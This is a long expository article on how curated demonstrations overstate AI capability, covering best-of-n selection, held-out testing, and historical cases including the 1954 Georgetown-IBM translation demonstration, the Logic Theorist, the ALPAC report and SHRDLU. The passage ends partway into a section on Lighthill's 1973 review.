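# Curated demonstrations and overclaimed AI capability, from the Georgetown-IBM translation of 1954 to 2026

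## How selected examples overstate what a system can do

A curated demonstration is a public showing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for which the presenters have selected the inputs or outputs. Developers have introduced AI systems this way since at least 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. Printed transcripts, sample texts, product videos and live robot appearances can all be curated demonstrations. The practice is not inherently false, since honest footage or an honest transcript shows that the system produced the result at least once.

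An overclaim is a statement that a system can do more than the evidence shown at the time supports. It remains an overclaim even if a later version of the system does what its makers announced. Most overclaims concern generality, which is how far a system's performance carries over to inputs its makers did not choose.

In a 2025 talk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", as recorded in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025). In several programming languages, the function any() returns "true" if at least one item on a list passes a test, and all() does so only if every item passes. Karpathy gave the example of a 2014 ride in a prototype Waymo car, which needed no human intervention. He thought afterwards that self-driving had arrived, but a great deal of work remained.

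### Why audiences fill in the rest

People often judge each other's abilities from small samples, and they are usually right, since someone who can solve a hard equation can usually do long division. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge machines the same way. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to human participants. ChatGPT got 82% right and the humans 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem had no correlation with how hard people found it. Other participants, who were asked to predict ChatGPT's performance, still expected it to fail more often on the problems that people find hard. They also raised their estimate of its ability more after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the finding is about how people judge a system. A presenter who shows one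 very difficult success will get the system more credit than that success warrants.

How widely people generalise is less settled. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 cases in which a person saw a language model's answer to one question and could then revise a prediction about another. For most randomly paired questions, people did not change their prediction. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes participants who expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. The two results are consistent if people generalise mainly between tasks they see as related. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that answers arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who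 has seen it solve the advanced problems may well trust it with all of mathematics. They also found that where mistakes had serious consequences, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models in particular.

### Four kinds of selection

A presenter who has worked with a system for months knows roughly which requests it handles, and can choose only those for a demonstration. Every output is genuine and the system runs unaided, but the audience never sees the requests that fail.

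Builders can also fit the system to the inputs, by choosing its rules, vocabulary or training data to suit the demonstration. In the extreme case, the program is a table of stored answers. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course note on machine learning, says that a builder who knew every input in advance might as well use "some form of lookup". Such a system can perform perfectly on the chosen inputs and have no ability beyond them. Systems that learn from data can also be fitted to their test inputs by accident, through contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data.

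Many systems give a different result each time they run, so a presenter can also produce n outputs and show only the best, which is called best-of-n selection.

Lastly, presenters can hide human help or editing. A person may steer a robot by remote control (teleoperation), or an editor may cut pauses and failed attempts from a video. This can mislead viewers more than the other practices do, because the system may not have done the task on its own even once.

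Presenters can select both prompts and outputs. Ten prompts with ten outputs each give a hundred candidates, of which a video may use three. Viewers cannot easily detect this selection, because a good output looks the same whether someone picked it or it came first. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrow version of this problem. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. In the paper's invented example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that a higher income and two more years of work would have secured the loan, but withholds another true explanation, that being male would have been enough.

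Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's actual ranking rule. Even auditors with full access to the procedure often could not tell picked explanations from unpicked ones. One reason is that the provider can look at the candidates first and then announce a reasonable-sounding rule that favours the one it prefers. The researchers therefore trust fixing the procedure beforehand more than inspecting the results. Someone demonstrating a product can do the same thing as the provider by deciding what counts as a good output after seeing the outputs.

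### The arithmetic of the best attempt and the clean run

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system succeeds on one attempt in ten (p = 0.1) and its presenter shows only the best of ten attempts (n = 10), it will appear to work about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If the presenter shows the best of fifty, the figure passes 99%.

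The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true of real systems. If a system always succeeds on one input in ten and always fails on the others, picking the best of ten attempts at each input still gives a success rate of 10%. But a presenter who chooses the inputs can reach 100%.

A viewer who sees a single success cannot estimate the system's success rate without knowing how many attempts it made, because one success in one attempt looks the same on screen as one success in a hundred.

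Best-of-n selection also occurs in ordinary research, with milder effects. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training or testing a model, and a researcher can try several and report the best result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), an analysis of 2,047 benchmark datasets, reports an average gain of 0.016 for the best of ten seeds and 0.026 for the best of a hundred, measured in AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain shrinks as datasets grow and effectively vanishes at around 5,000 examples, because a test score averages over many items and most of the luck cancels out. A single displayed output involves no averaging, so ten tries can raise the chance of having a success to show from 10% to 65%.

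A different calculation applies when a system makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is f, the probability that it handles sixty randomly drawn inputs without a failure is (1 − f)^60, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.049. Sixty successes therefore put the failure rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. By the same rule, lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

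Estimating a program's failure rate from a test depends on drawing the inputs at random. If the builders designed the program around sixty particular inputs, it would almost certainly handle those sixty correctly, whatever it did with others. A clean run would be equally likely whether the program failed on 1% or 99% of other inputs, so it puts no bound on the failure rate.

### Held-out tests

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which uses data kept from the developers while they built the system. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes the traditional form, in which researchers train a model from scratch on one portion of the data and evaluate it on the rest. In a common-task evaluation, an outside body runs the test and scores all teams on the same held-out data, so presenters cannot choose the inputs or easily fit their systems to them. A team can still submit its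 best of many attempts, so the rules must also fix the number of attempts or require teams to disclose it. If hidden human help is possible, someone other than the developer must watch the system run.

Researchers seldom keep test data as secret as the theory requires. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt traces benchmarks with test sets to the late 1950s and notes that the statistical rule was to lock the test set in a vault, while machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Developers could then adjust a system, check its score and adjust again. The resulting gains are adaptive overfitting, which *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) treats as one source of inflated accuracy in the scientific literature. Another is publication bias. Teams with poor results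 tend not to publish them, so readers may not know how many attempts lie behind a field's published successes, even if every paper is honest.

Hardt views benchmarks more favorably than this history suggests. Rankings of models on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test that researchers reused for nearly a decade, mostly held up on other datasets, but the absolute scores did not. A claim that one system is better than another may therefore hold up even when the test has been overused, while a claim that a system is right 95% of the time does not. Public announcements often make the second kind of claim. Hardt adds that models now train on large crawls of the web, so evaluators no longer know which test material was in a model's training data, which could make the rankings unreliable too.

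### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist, an early AI program, shows why it is useful to report how many problems a system attempted as well as how many it solved. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created it in 1955–56 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that matched the target formula once its variables were replaced with expressions. If that failed, it tried to work through an intermediate step. To prove q, for instance, it might find a theorem of the form "p implies q" and then try to prove p. It stopped when it reached a limit on effort.

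In May 1956, Newell and Simon wrote that their program, the Logic Theorist, would prove the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. No computer had yet run the program, and they based the forecast on a trial in which Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted out its parts by hand. A year later, Newell, Shaw and Simon corrected the forecast by publishing results from RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, on which the program had proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. They also discussed individual failures and explained why the program's methods could not prove theorem 2.13.

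The program's most famous result was a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter than the one in the book and delighted Russell. That theorem was not among the 52 in the run. Shown alone as a curated demonstration, the proof would have given no hint that the program failed on more than a quarter of those 52. Taking the theorems in the book's order also kept the experimenters from skipping hard ones. The run was still not a held-out test, because they had picked the chapter and knew it well while they wrote the program. The 73% success rate applies to elementary logic and is not evidence about the rest of mathematics.

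In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) got a version of the program running again and reported 16 proofs in 23 attempts, or 70%. The closeness to the original 73% is a coincidence. Shrager used code that Einar Stefferud had rewritten for teaching in 1963, and seven of the 23 theorems come from the third and fourth chapters. The 1957 program could use every preceding theorem, including those it had failed to prove, while Shrager's run could use a theorem only after proving it. Shrager also limited effort to 20,000 machine cycles, and the 1957 paper does not seem to state the limit it used.

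Later in the year, Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran two versions on the original 52 theorems, after repairing bugs in both.

| Run | Code | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957 | JOHNNIAC version | First 52 of chapter 2 | 38 |
| Shrager, 2026 | 1963 teaching version | 16 from chapter 2, 7 from chapters 3 and 4 | 16 |
| Moews and Shrager, 2026 | 1956 published version | First 52 of chapter 2 | 40 |
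| Moews and Shrager, 2026 | 1963 teaching version | First 52 of chapter 2 | 33, plus 2 doubtful |

One of the doubtful proofs is of theorem 2.13, which the program should have been unable to prove. Moews and Shrager traced the proof to a faulty rule in the 1963 code. The program correctly concludes "q or s" from "q or r" and "r implies s". But it also concludes "q is equivalent to s" from "q is equivalent to r" and "r implies s", which does not necessarily follow.

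Shrager had printed two proofs as illustrations, and the longer one, of theorem 4.25, appears to rest on this mistake. Its trace goes from "P is equivalent to P" and "P implies P or P" to "P is equivalent to P or P". The theorem is true, but the same reasoning would prove that P is equivalent to "P or Q", which is false. So even when a report counts every attempt, some of its reported successes may not be real. In this case the code was public, and the correction took about eight months.

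### Prevention and correction

A test or disclosure rule may stop an overclaim before publication, someone may correct it afterwards, or it may go unnoticed. The value of a correction depends heavily on how soon it comes and who makes it. A correction made within days may reach most of the people who heard the claim, while one made ten years later will mainly interest historians.

Prevention is much harder to study, because a prevented overclaim usually leaves no record. A developer who runs a held-out test, sees a poor score and drops the announcement has nothing to publish and little reason to mention the test. Most known cases are therefore ones where prevention failed, so counting them cannot show how often it succeeds. Researchers can get better, though indirect, evidence by comparing developers' claims before and after a field adopted a shared test, or by looking for published failure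 counts where a developer could have shown only a few successes.

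## The Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration, 1954

Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated Russian-to-English machine translation on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. Many American newspapers put the story on their front pages, and most of their readers had never heard of machine translation. The program did translate the sentences without human help, but its builders had chosen all of them and written the dictionary around them. Twelve years passed before an official committee compared the results with machine translations of ordinary text.

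### The builders and the event

Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. In June 1952 he went to the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, he had written a talk expressing grave doubts about the idea but destroyed the script on the way. After the conference, he wanted to try a small working experiment, and Thomas J. Watson, IBM's chairman and an old friend, agreed to collaborate.

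Cuthbert Hurd, the head of IBM's Applied Science division, ran the project with Dostert. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist who knew Russian well, worked out the translation rules. Officials in Washington who knew no Russian tried the rules by hand and got the right translations. Peter Sheridan, an IBM mathematician, then turned the rules into about 2,400 program steps for the company's 701 computer. In *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, Garvin (1967) wrote that the computer run was an interesting programming exercise but showed nothing about translation that was not already in the written rules.

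IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), says that Georgetown's own linguists submitted "more than sixty" sentences. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto cards in Roman letters, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. The release calls the result "an unqualified success". Ubell's front-page report in the *New York Herald Tribune*, *It's all done by machine* (1954), adds that random errors shut the computer down twice during the demonstration. These seem to have been machine faults, not mistranslations.

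Reports at the time printed only twelve of the sentences. About fifty years later, Hutchins pieced together a list of 61 in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, mainly from 49 that Garvin had published in 1967. The total fits IBM's figure, although Hutchins thinks the organisers may have cut the demonstration short.

### How the rules worked

The dictionary had 250 entries. Some were stems or endings, because the program split certain Russian words in two, but the newspapers called them all words. Each entry had one or two English translations and up to three numerical tags. A tag beginning with 1 started a rule, and its second digit was the rule's number. Tags beginning with 2 were cues that the program looked for in neighbouring entries when it applied a rule. If an entry had no tag beginning with 1, the program copied out its translation.

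| Entry | First translation | Second translation | Tag that starts a rule | Cues for other entries' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gyeneral | general | | | 21 |
| mayor | major | | 110 | |
| nauka | a science | the science | | 242 |
| o | about | of | 141 | 23 |
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | 25 |
| -a | of | (nothing) | 131 | 222, 25 |
| -ya | of | (nothing) | 131 | 221, 25 |

IBM explained two cases in its press release. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the program had to reverse the word order. When it reached *mayor*, tag 110 started rule 1, which checked whether the previous word had tag 21. *Gyeneral* did, so the program printed the translations of the two words in reverse order. Without tag 21, it would have kept the Russian order.

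The other case was *nauka o*, "science of". The word *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its tag, 141, triggered rule 4. This rule checked the preceding word for 241, which meant "take the first translation", or 242, which meant "take the second". *Nauka* had 242, so the program printed "of".

Several rules could act on one word. In *vyelyichyina ugla*, "magnitude of angle", the program split *ugla* into *ugl-* and *-a*. Tag 121 on the stem started rule 2, which checked the ending, found 222 and chose "angle". The ending *-ya*, tagged 221, would have led it to choose "coal". Tag 131 on *-a* then started rule 3, which looked for a 23 just before the ending, found none, printed "of" and moved it in front of "angle". *Newsweek* credited the choice between coal and angle to rules of "context and syntax". But Hutchins points out that these are two separate Russian words with different endings, so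 the program could tell them apart by spelling alone.

### What the design left out

The rules could check only the item immediately to the left or right, choose between at most two translations, and swap only two neighbouring items. Russian marks a noun's role by its ending, where English often uses a preposition, and the right preposition depends on the sentence. Garvin gave each ending a single preposition, the one that "impressionistically seemed the most frequent". He wrote that where a correct choice needed a rule the program lacked, a translation that suited the test sentences was "arbitrarily placed into the glossary".

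The sentences avoided most of the remaining difficulties. Michael Zarechnak, another member of the Georgetown group, later noted that they contained no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translator must decide where English needs "a" or "the". The linguists used few sentences that needed articles in English, and tied the articles to particular words. The published rules do not explain how the program chose between "a science" and "the science".

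The program also had no grammatical categories such as noun or verb, and it could not find the subject of a sentence. The effect is clearest with the verb *yavlyayetsya*, which the dictionary translated as either "appears" or "constitutes". Rule 4 chose between them by checking the code of the preceding word. "Vladimir" had code 241, which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", while the Russian for "understanding" had code 242, which gave "International understanding constitutes an important factor".

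In another sentence, "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but "compounds" is next to the verb. The linguists therefore put code 242 on "compounds", which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery". The Russian verb in this sentence often means "is". If someone had added the Russian for "director" to the dictionary and entered a sentence meaning "Vladimir is the director", the translation would still have begun "Vladimir appears".

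### Chemistry sentences and general-interest sentences

Most of the sentences described industrial chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". These patterns could take new words. For instance, the dictionary gave iron and copper the same tag, so the program could translate "Iron is obtained out of ore" and "Copper is obtained out of ore" in the same way, and another metal with that tag would also have worked. Garvin wrote that the program could translate any sentence within its narrow specifications once the dictionary had the necessary entries. Hutchins accepts this only for the chemistry sentences, and adds that the program still covered no substantial part of organic chemistry.

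About a dozen sentences were longer and dealt with politics, law, military affairs and everyday life. Hutchins concludes that the linguists designed the dictionary entries and tags for these sentences specially for the demonstration. For example, one of the translations stored for the word *klyinom* was the whole phrase "in wedge formation", which was used in "Troops line up in wedge formation". The verb in "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" had two translations, "we transmit" and "transmit", and a rule to choose between them, but that verb form occurs in no other surviving sentence. Adding words to the dictionary would not have made this part of the system much more general.

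The newspapers preferred to quote the general-interest sentences, which their readers could judge more easily. IBM had encouraged this with a press release that quoted three translations, none of them about chemistry: the one about transmitting thoughts, the one about international understanding, and "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". Nearly every paper repeated them. Even *Polyglot Brainchild* (1954), an article in the chemistry magazine Chemical Week, opened with the sentence about thoughts and followed it with the one about angles. The public therefore mostly saw the sentences that gave the least evidence of what the program could do with new text.

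### What the press disclosed

The press did report the system's size. Plumb's *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), on the front page of the *New York Times*, gave the 250-word vocabulary and the six rules, and noted that the test messages stayed "within the 250-word range". It also said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. In London, The Times' *Language Machine Demonstration* (1954) likewise reported 250 words and "no practical limit". Chemical and Engineering News' *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) gave the six rules, the 250 words and the sixty or so sentences, but its introduction said that Russian scientific works "are being translated to English".

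These reports treated the 250-word vocabulary as something IBM could expand by adding storage. Hurd told Plumb that the 701 could hold about a million five-letter words, more than the number of entries in an unabridged English dictionary. But the main difficulty was that a linguist had to fit each word's tags to the words that might appear next to it, and more storage did not help with that.

Readers needed to know how the dictionary and the sentences were related, and IBM's release came close to telling them. It said that the linguists first wrote out Russian sentences and then worked out how to place the tags so that the right English would result. In Plumb's account, the scholars first assembled a vocabulary covering seven broad fields and then found the rules of syntax. His readers could reasonably take the sentences for samples of what the machine could do with those 250 words. The disclosed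 numbers were accurate, but readers could not tell from them that the builders had fitted the system to its test.

Dostert also made the machine sound more discerning than it was. He told Plumb that it would reject an incoherent statement and ring a bell. The published rules contain no test of whether a sentence makes sense, so the bell probably rang when the program could not find a matching entry or tag.

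Three days after the demonstration, the New York Herald Tribune's editorial *Electronic Linguistics* (1954) gave the machine an "A" grade in grammar. The linguist Mario Pei replied within the week in a letter to the paper, *A Word on Languages* (1954), complaining of "paeans of praise" for a gadget that showed promise of translating "very, very simple sentences". He was defending constructed languages such as Esperanto, which he thought critics held to a stricter standard. In October 1955, Ornstein warned the readers of *Science* that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved when it was not. Hutchins found almost no one else who said so in a publication for general readers.

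### The forecasts

Dostert said in the release that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, but he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Hurd said IBM would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954), in the *Christian Science Monitor*, said the 701 would cope just as easily with another language.

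Ubell wrote in the *Herald Tribune* that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", choosing the right senses of "taxied" and "apron". No other newspaper printed this prediction, and Hutchins suspects that it was Ubell's own.

Dostert's most specific estimate was that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is eighty times the 1954 vocabulary with about seventeen times as many rules. The 1954 coding gave little support for this, because each cue had to work for many combinations of words. *Nauka* had the cue 242 so that a following *o* would be translated as "of". The same cue would have selected the second translation of any other word that used rule 4, even when that translation was wrong. The linguists could avoid such clashes in sixty sentences they had written themselves, but hardly in ordinary text with a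 vocabulary of 20,000 words.

### Funding and the end of the 1954 coding

One of Dostert's aims was to attract research money, and the demonstration did so. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of his, supported a large project at Georgetown, at first mostly through the National Science Foundation. Hutchins calls this the immediate result, but the first Georgetown grant listed in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) dates from June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The listed grants total about $1.7 million by 1963. MIT, the University of Washington and several European groups also began or expanded research in 1954 and 1955, and Hutchins credits the demonstration with stimulating this work.

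The new Georgetown project had more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. By January 1957 the project had split into four groups with competing methods, and Garvin led one of the groups. The people best placed to extend the 1954 system had found that they could not, but their decision to abandon its coding received far less publicity than the demonstration.

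A Soviet system from the same period suggests that small size was not what limited the Georgetown program. Researchers in Moscow had read about the demonstration, and by 1956 they had a prototype that translated English into Russian with a dictionary of 952 English words. It too made a series of yes-or-no choices based mostly on neighbouring words. But its dictionary recorded parts of speech and other grammatical information and allowed more than two translations per word. Hutchins judges that these features made it easy for the Moscow group to extend the system to new subjects.

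### Defenders and critics

Dostert called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first powered flights. Hutchins thinks this modest description counts in Dostert's favour, since Dostert and Garvin presented the system as a first effort, not a prototype. Members of the Georgetown group denied rigging anything. The computer produced the translations by running a program that they had specified in advance and based on linguistic principles. All earlier work on machine translation had been theory or simulation with paper and punched cards, so running a program on a commercial computer was an achievement.

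This defence works better against a charge of fraud than against one of overclaiming. Dostert said in the press release that the feasibility of electronic translation was "definitely established", and a year later he wrote that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation". Hutchins finds that so small an experiment gave little basis for such claims. The comparison with Kitty Hawk also implied that others could build on the first machine, but Georgetown's own researchers tried to do so and failed.

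Other research groups had learned of the project from the newspapers and disliked that way of announcing results. They also objected that the system was shown while obviously incomplete, and that the sentences presented as translations could only have been retrieved whole from the computer's memory. Hutchins accepts this last charge for the general-interest sentences and partly for the chemistry ones. Taken literally, the charge is too strong, because the program assembled each sentence from separate entries. But when an entry has been written for one sentence, assembling that sentence shows hardly more ability than retrieving it.

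Georgetown's researchers remained under suspicion for years. In September 1961 Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left the university to start a company, demonstrated a system at a conference in Teddington, England. It produced excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*, but the demonstrators refused every audience request to try other Russian texts. Hutchins regards this as clear deception, and adds that the Georgetown group had not approved it.

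### The ALPAC comparison

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The committee's 1966 report printed recent output from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology.

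The Bunker-Ramo Corporation's system often printed several possible translations and left the choice to the reader, as in "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope". Computer Concepts' program left many Russian words untranslated, as in short orbital flights "are BEZOPASNYMI", where the Russian word means "safe". The US Air Force's system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The fourth system, at the European atomic agency Euratom, was essentially Georgetown's later one, and it translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets".

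The committee followed these passages with eleven sentences from the 1954 system, including "TNT is produced from coal" and "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine". It said the older translations were more readable than the newer ones, and called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". Nearly all eleven sentences follow the chemistry patterns, so the committee was quoting the part of the system that had some generality.

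The report also cited a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which measured how well people could use machine translations. Participants read Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force system, and that output corrected by a human editor. The figures below compare readers of the two machine versions with readers of the human translation.

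| Subject | Version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw machine output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics | Edited machine output | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences | Raw machine output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences | Edited machine output | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Raw output was therefore usable to some extent, but readers took longer to read it and understood less. In the earth sciences, editing restored very little of the lost comprehension. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it had to edit them, and the work took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

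The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended supporting linguistics as a science and improving human translation, partly with aids such as automatic glossaries. It also called for practical ways to evaluate translations, which the field later developed in contests on shared, unseen texts. In a statement printed with the report, Pierce wrote that small-scale experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". He wanted future research to use grammars and dictionaries large enough for real problems.

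### Objections to ALPAC

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison with 1954 a major flaw in the committee's method. The committee compared general-purpose systems working on unprepared text with a small demonstration program built for a fixed set of sentences. Its report also did not mention that two of the four newer systems, those of Bunker-Ramo and Computer Concepts, were still experimental prototypes.

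The objection is right that the comparison cannot show that machine translation had become worse since 1954, because the 1954 program was never run on the space-biology article. It would almost certainly have failed at once, since the article begins with the words "Biological experiments" and neither word occurs in any surviving 1954 sentence. But the committee described the older material as "simple, or selected, text" and said in a footnote that excellent output on such text had no practical significance. The comparison is good evidence for the narrower point that good translations of selected sentences had been a poor guide to how systems would handle ordinary scientific prose.

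Hutchins also criticises the scope of the report. The committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, found more than enough human translators to meet it, and ignored commerce and other languages. He thinks its widely quoted figure of $20 million for government spending on machine translation was too high, and puts the true figure nearer $12–13 million. The $20 million included the committee's own costs, research at the University of Pennsylvania that was not directly about translation, and military money that probably went largely to computer equipment. On the main question, however, he agrees that the quality was poor and did not appear to justify the money.

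The report largely ended American government funding of machine translation for about two decades, although the decline had started earlier. Georgetown's project had received nothing since 1963, and Harvard's closed in 1964. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

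## SHRDLU and AM: programs known through their published transcripts

In the ALPAC report of 1966, Pierce warned that miniature models of language had proved deceptive. Two years later Terry Winograd, a graduate student at MIT, began writing SHRDLU, a program that depended on such a model. SHRDLU, which he finished in 1970, held typed conversations in English about toy blocks on a simulated table. In 1976 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University completed AM, a program that generated concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. Most people knew the two programs only from transcripts that Winograd and Lenat had selected. Both men wrote openly about many of the limits, but readers had little way to find out how either program behaved outside its transcript.

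### How SHRDLU handled a sentence

Winograd argued in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) that a program needs knowledge of its subject to understand language, but that trying to supply everything a person knows would be foolish. He therefore gave SHRDLU thorough knowledge of a very small world, which held a table, a box, some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot hand that existed only on a screen.

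SHRDLU had three main parts. A parser worked out the grammar of a sentence, a set of semantic routines worked out what its words and phrases referred to, and a deductive system answered questions and planned actions. SHRDLU represented its world of blocks as a list of facts such as "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2". It used all three parts while analysing a sentence, so a fact about the blocks could resolve a grammatical ambiguity.

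One command in the published dialogue was "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean that a blue pyramid on a block should go into the box, or that the blue pyramid should go onto a block already in the box. The parser first read "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object. Since "the" implies a particular object, the semantic routines immediately searched the list of facts for a match. They found none because the blue pyramid was not on a block, so the parser went back and took "the blue pyramid" alone as the object and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.

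The deductive system then treated the command as a goal and broke it down into smaller goals, each with its own procedure. To grasp an object, for example, the program checked that the object was movable and that the hand was not already holding it. If the hand held something else, another procedure first found an empty place on the table and put that object there. After carrying out the command, the program printed "OK".

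SHRDLU also kept a record of its goals, which it used to answer questions about its actions. When the user asked why it had moved a pyramid, it gave the goal one level up, "to get rid of it". When the user kept asking "why?", it gave successively higher goals until it reached "because you asked me to".

This design generalized to some extent within the world of blocks. If a blue pyramid had stood on a block outside the box, the same search would have found it, and the parser would have chosen the other reading. The Georgetown program's tags, by contrast, could not use any information from outside the sentence. Users could also teach SHRDLU new words. After the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program reported that there were no steeples and then built one on request.

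### What Winograd said about the dialogue

Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, said he had "very carefully worked through, line by line" SHRDLU's famous conversation. He said the program had "some probability" of answering a question that was not in the dialogue, and would probably manage if the question was reasonably close in form and content to one that was. Nobody had tried to make SHRDLU into something other people could use to move blocks around. "Pressure was for something you could demo," he said, and he thought AI had suffered a lot from this. He compared the results to Potemkin villages, with too little structure behind the front to work more generally.

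In the 1973 chapter he had written that the dialogue "does not make use of specially included patterns". The two statements are compatible because a programmer can correct general rules until every line of a chosen conversation works, without storing any answers. Like the Georgetown sentences, the finished conversation cannot show how often the rules work in other conversations.

The dialogue does include refusals, such as "I can't" when SHRDLU was told to stack two pyramids and "I don't know" when it was asked whether one pyramid could support another. But Winograd's comments present most of these lines as features, and none of them shows the program misinterpreting the user without detecting the error. Winograd also seems to have edited the conversation for print. His commentary refers to the command about the blue pyramid as sentence 36, but it is number 34 in the chapter, and a version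 he later put on the web has two more exchanges before it.

Winograd warned that "the surface appearance" of a program's output can be deceptive. He thought two earlier language programs, ELIZA and STUDENT, were impressive only because their designers had severely restricted the kind of understanding the programs needed. He also wrote that SHRDLU had only the most primitive form of reasoning about what a speaker wants. A person who hears "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke" will take "it" to be the bottle if the speaker has just asked for furniture polish, and the table if the speaker has asked for the tool box.

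### Attempts to run SHRDLU again

People who knew SHRDLU disagree about how well it worked. *SHRDLU resurrection*, a web page started in 2002, collects their accounts. Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student at MIT, remembered that the original program "ran like a top and never broke". Henry Baker, who saw it running at MIT, said it crashed "a lot". By 1974 Vaughan Pratt could not get a sensible response from it, and Gerald Sussman told him it had worked when Winograd demonstrated it. One member of Winograd's thesis committee never got to try it himself.

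Some of the disagreement may arise because these people are describing the program at different times, since changes to MIT's operating system gradually broke it. But none of them counted how many new sentences it could handle, and a program that never crashes may still misunderstand most of what users type.

The source code has not settled the matter. McDonald said that Winograd, in the rush before his thesis defence, changed the running program directly and never copied the changes back into the source. Part of the software also relied on numerical addresses inside the operating system, which nobody could reconstruct by about 1977. Students at the University of Missouri-Rolla later converted the code for modern computers. According to *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), their version crashes easily and cannot reproduce the whole dialogue, but it handles a large portion of the original sentences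 and "many reasonable variations". It accepts the command to stack several blocks only if the user leaves out "will you please", and then stacks just two of them. Its handling of variations is evidence of some generality, but its failures are harder to interpret because they could come from the original program, the missing changes or the conversion.

In 2023 a programmer wrote a new system in another language that reproduced the complete dialogue. This is weak evidence about the original system, since anyone with the transcript can fit a new program to it.

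The case for SHRDLU as an advance rests more on its design than on its dialogue. McDonald thought its parser would still be competitive decades later, and credited Winograd with the idea of representing meanings as procedures. The web page reports finding few later projects as ambitious or as general. Winograd said in 2004 that trying to extend SHRDLU beyond small worlds had shown him its limitations and changed his views of AI. He saw "fundamental gulfs" between how such programs operate and what happens in human brains.

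### Lighthill and McDermott

Some critics made similar points while this research was still new. James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed AI for the UK's Science Research Council in a 1973 report. He judged that the field had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, where the number of possibilities grew explosively.

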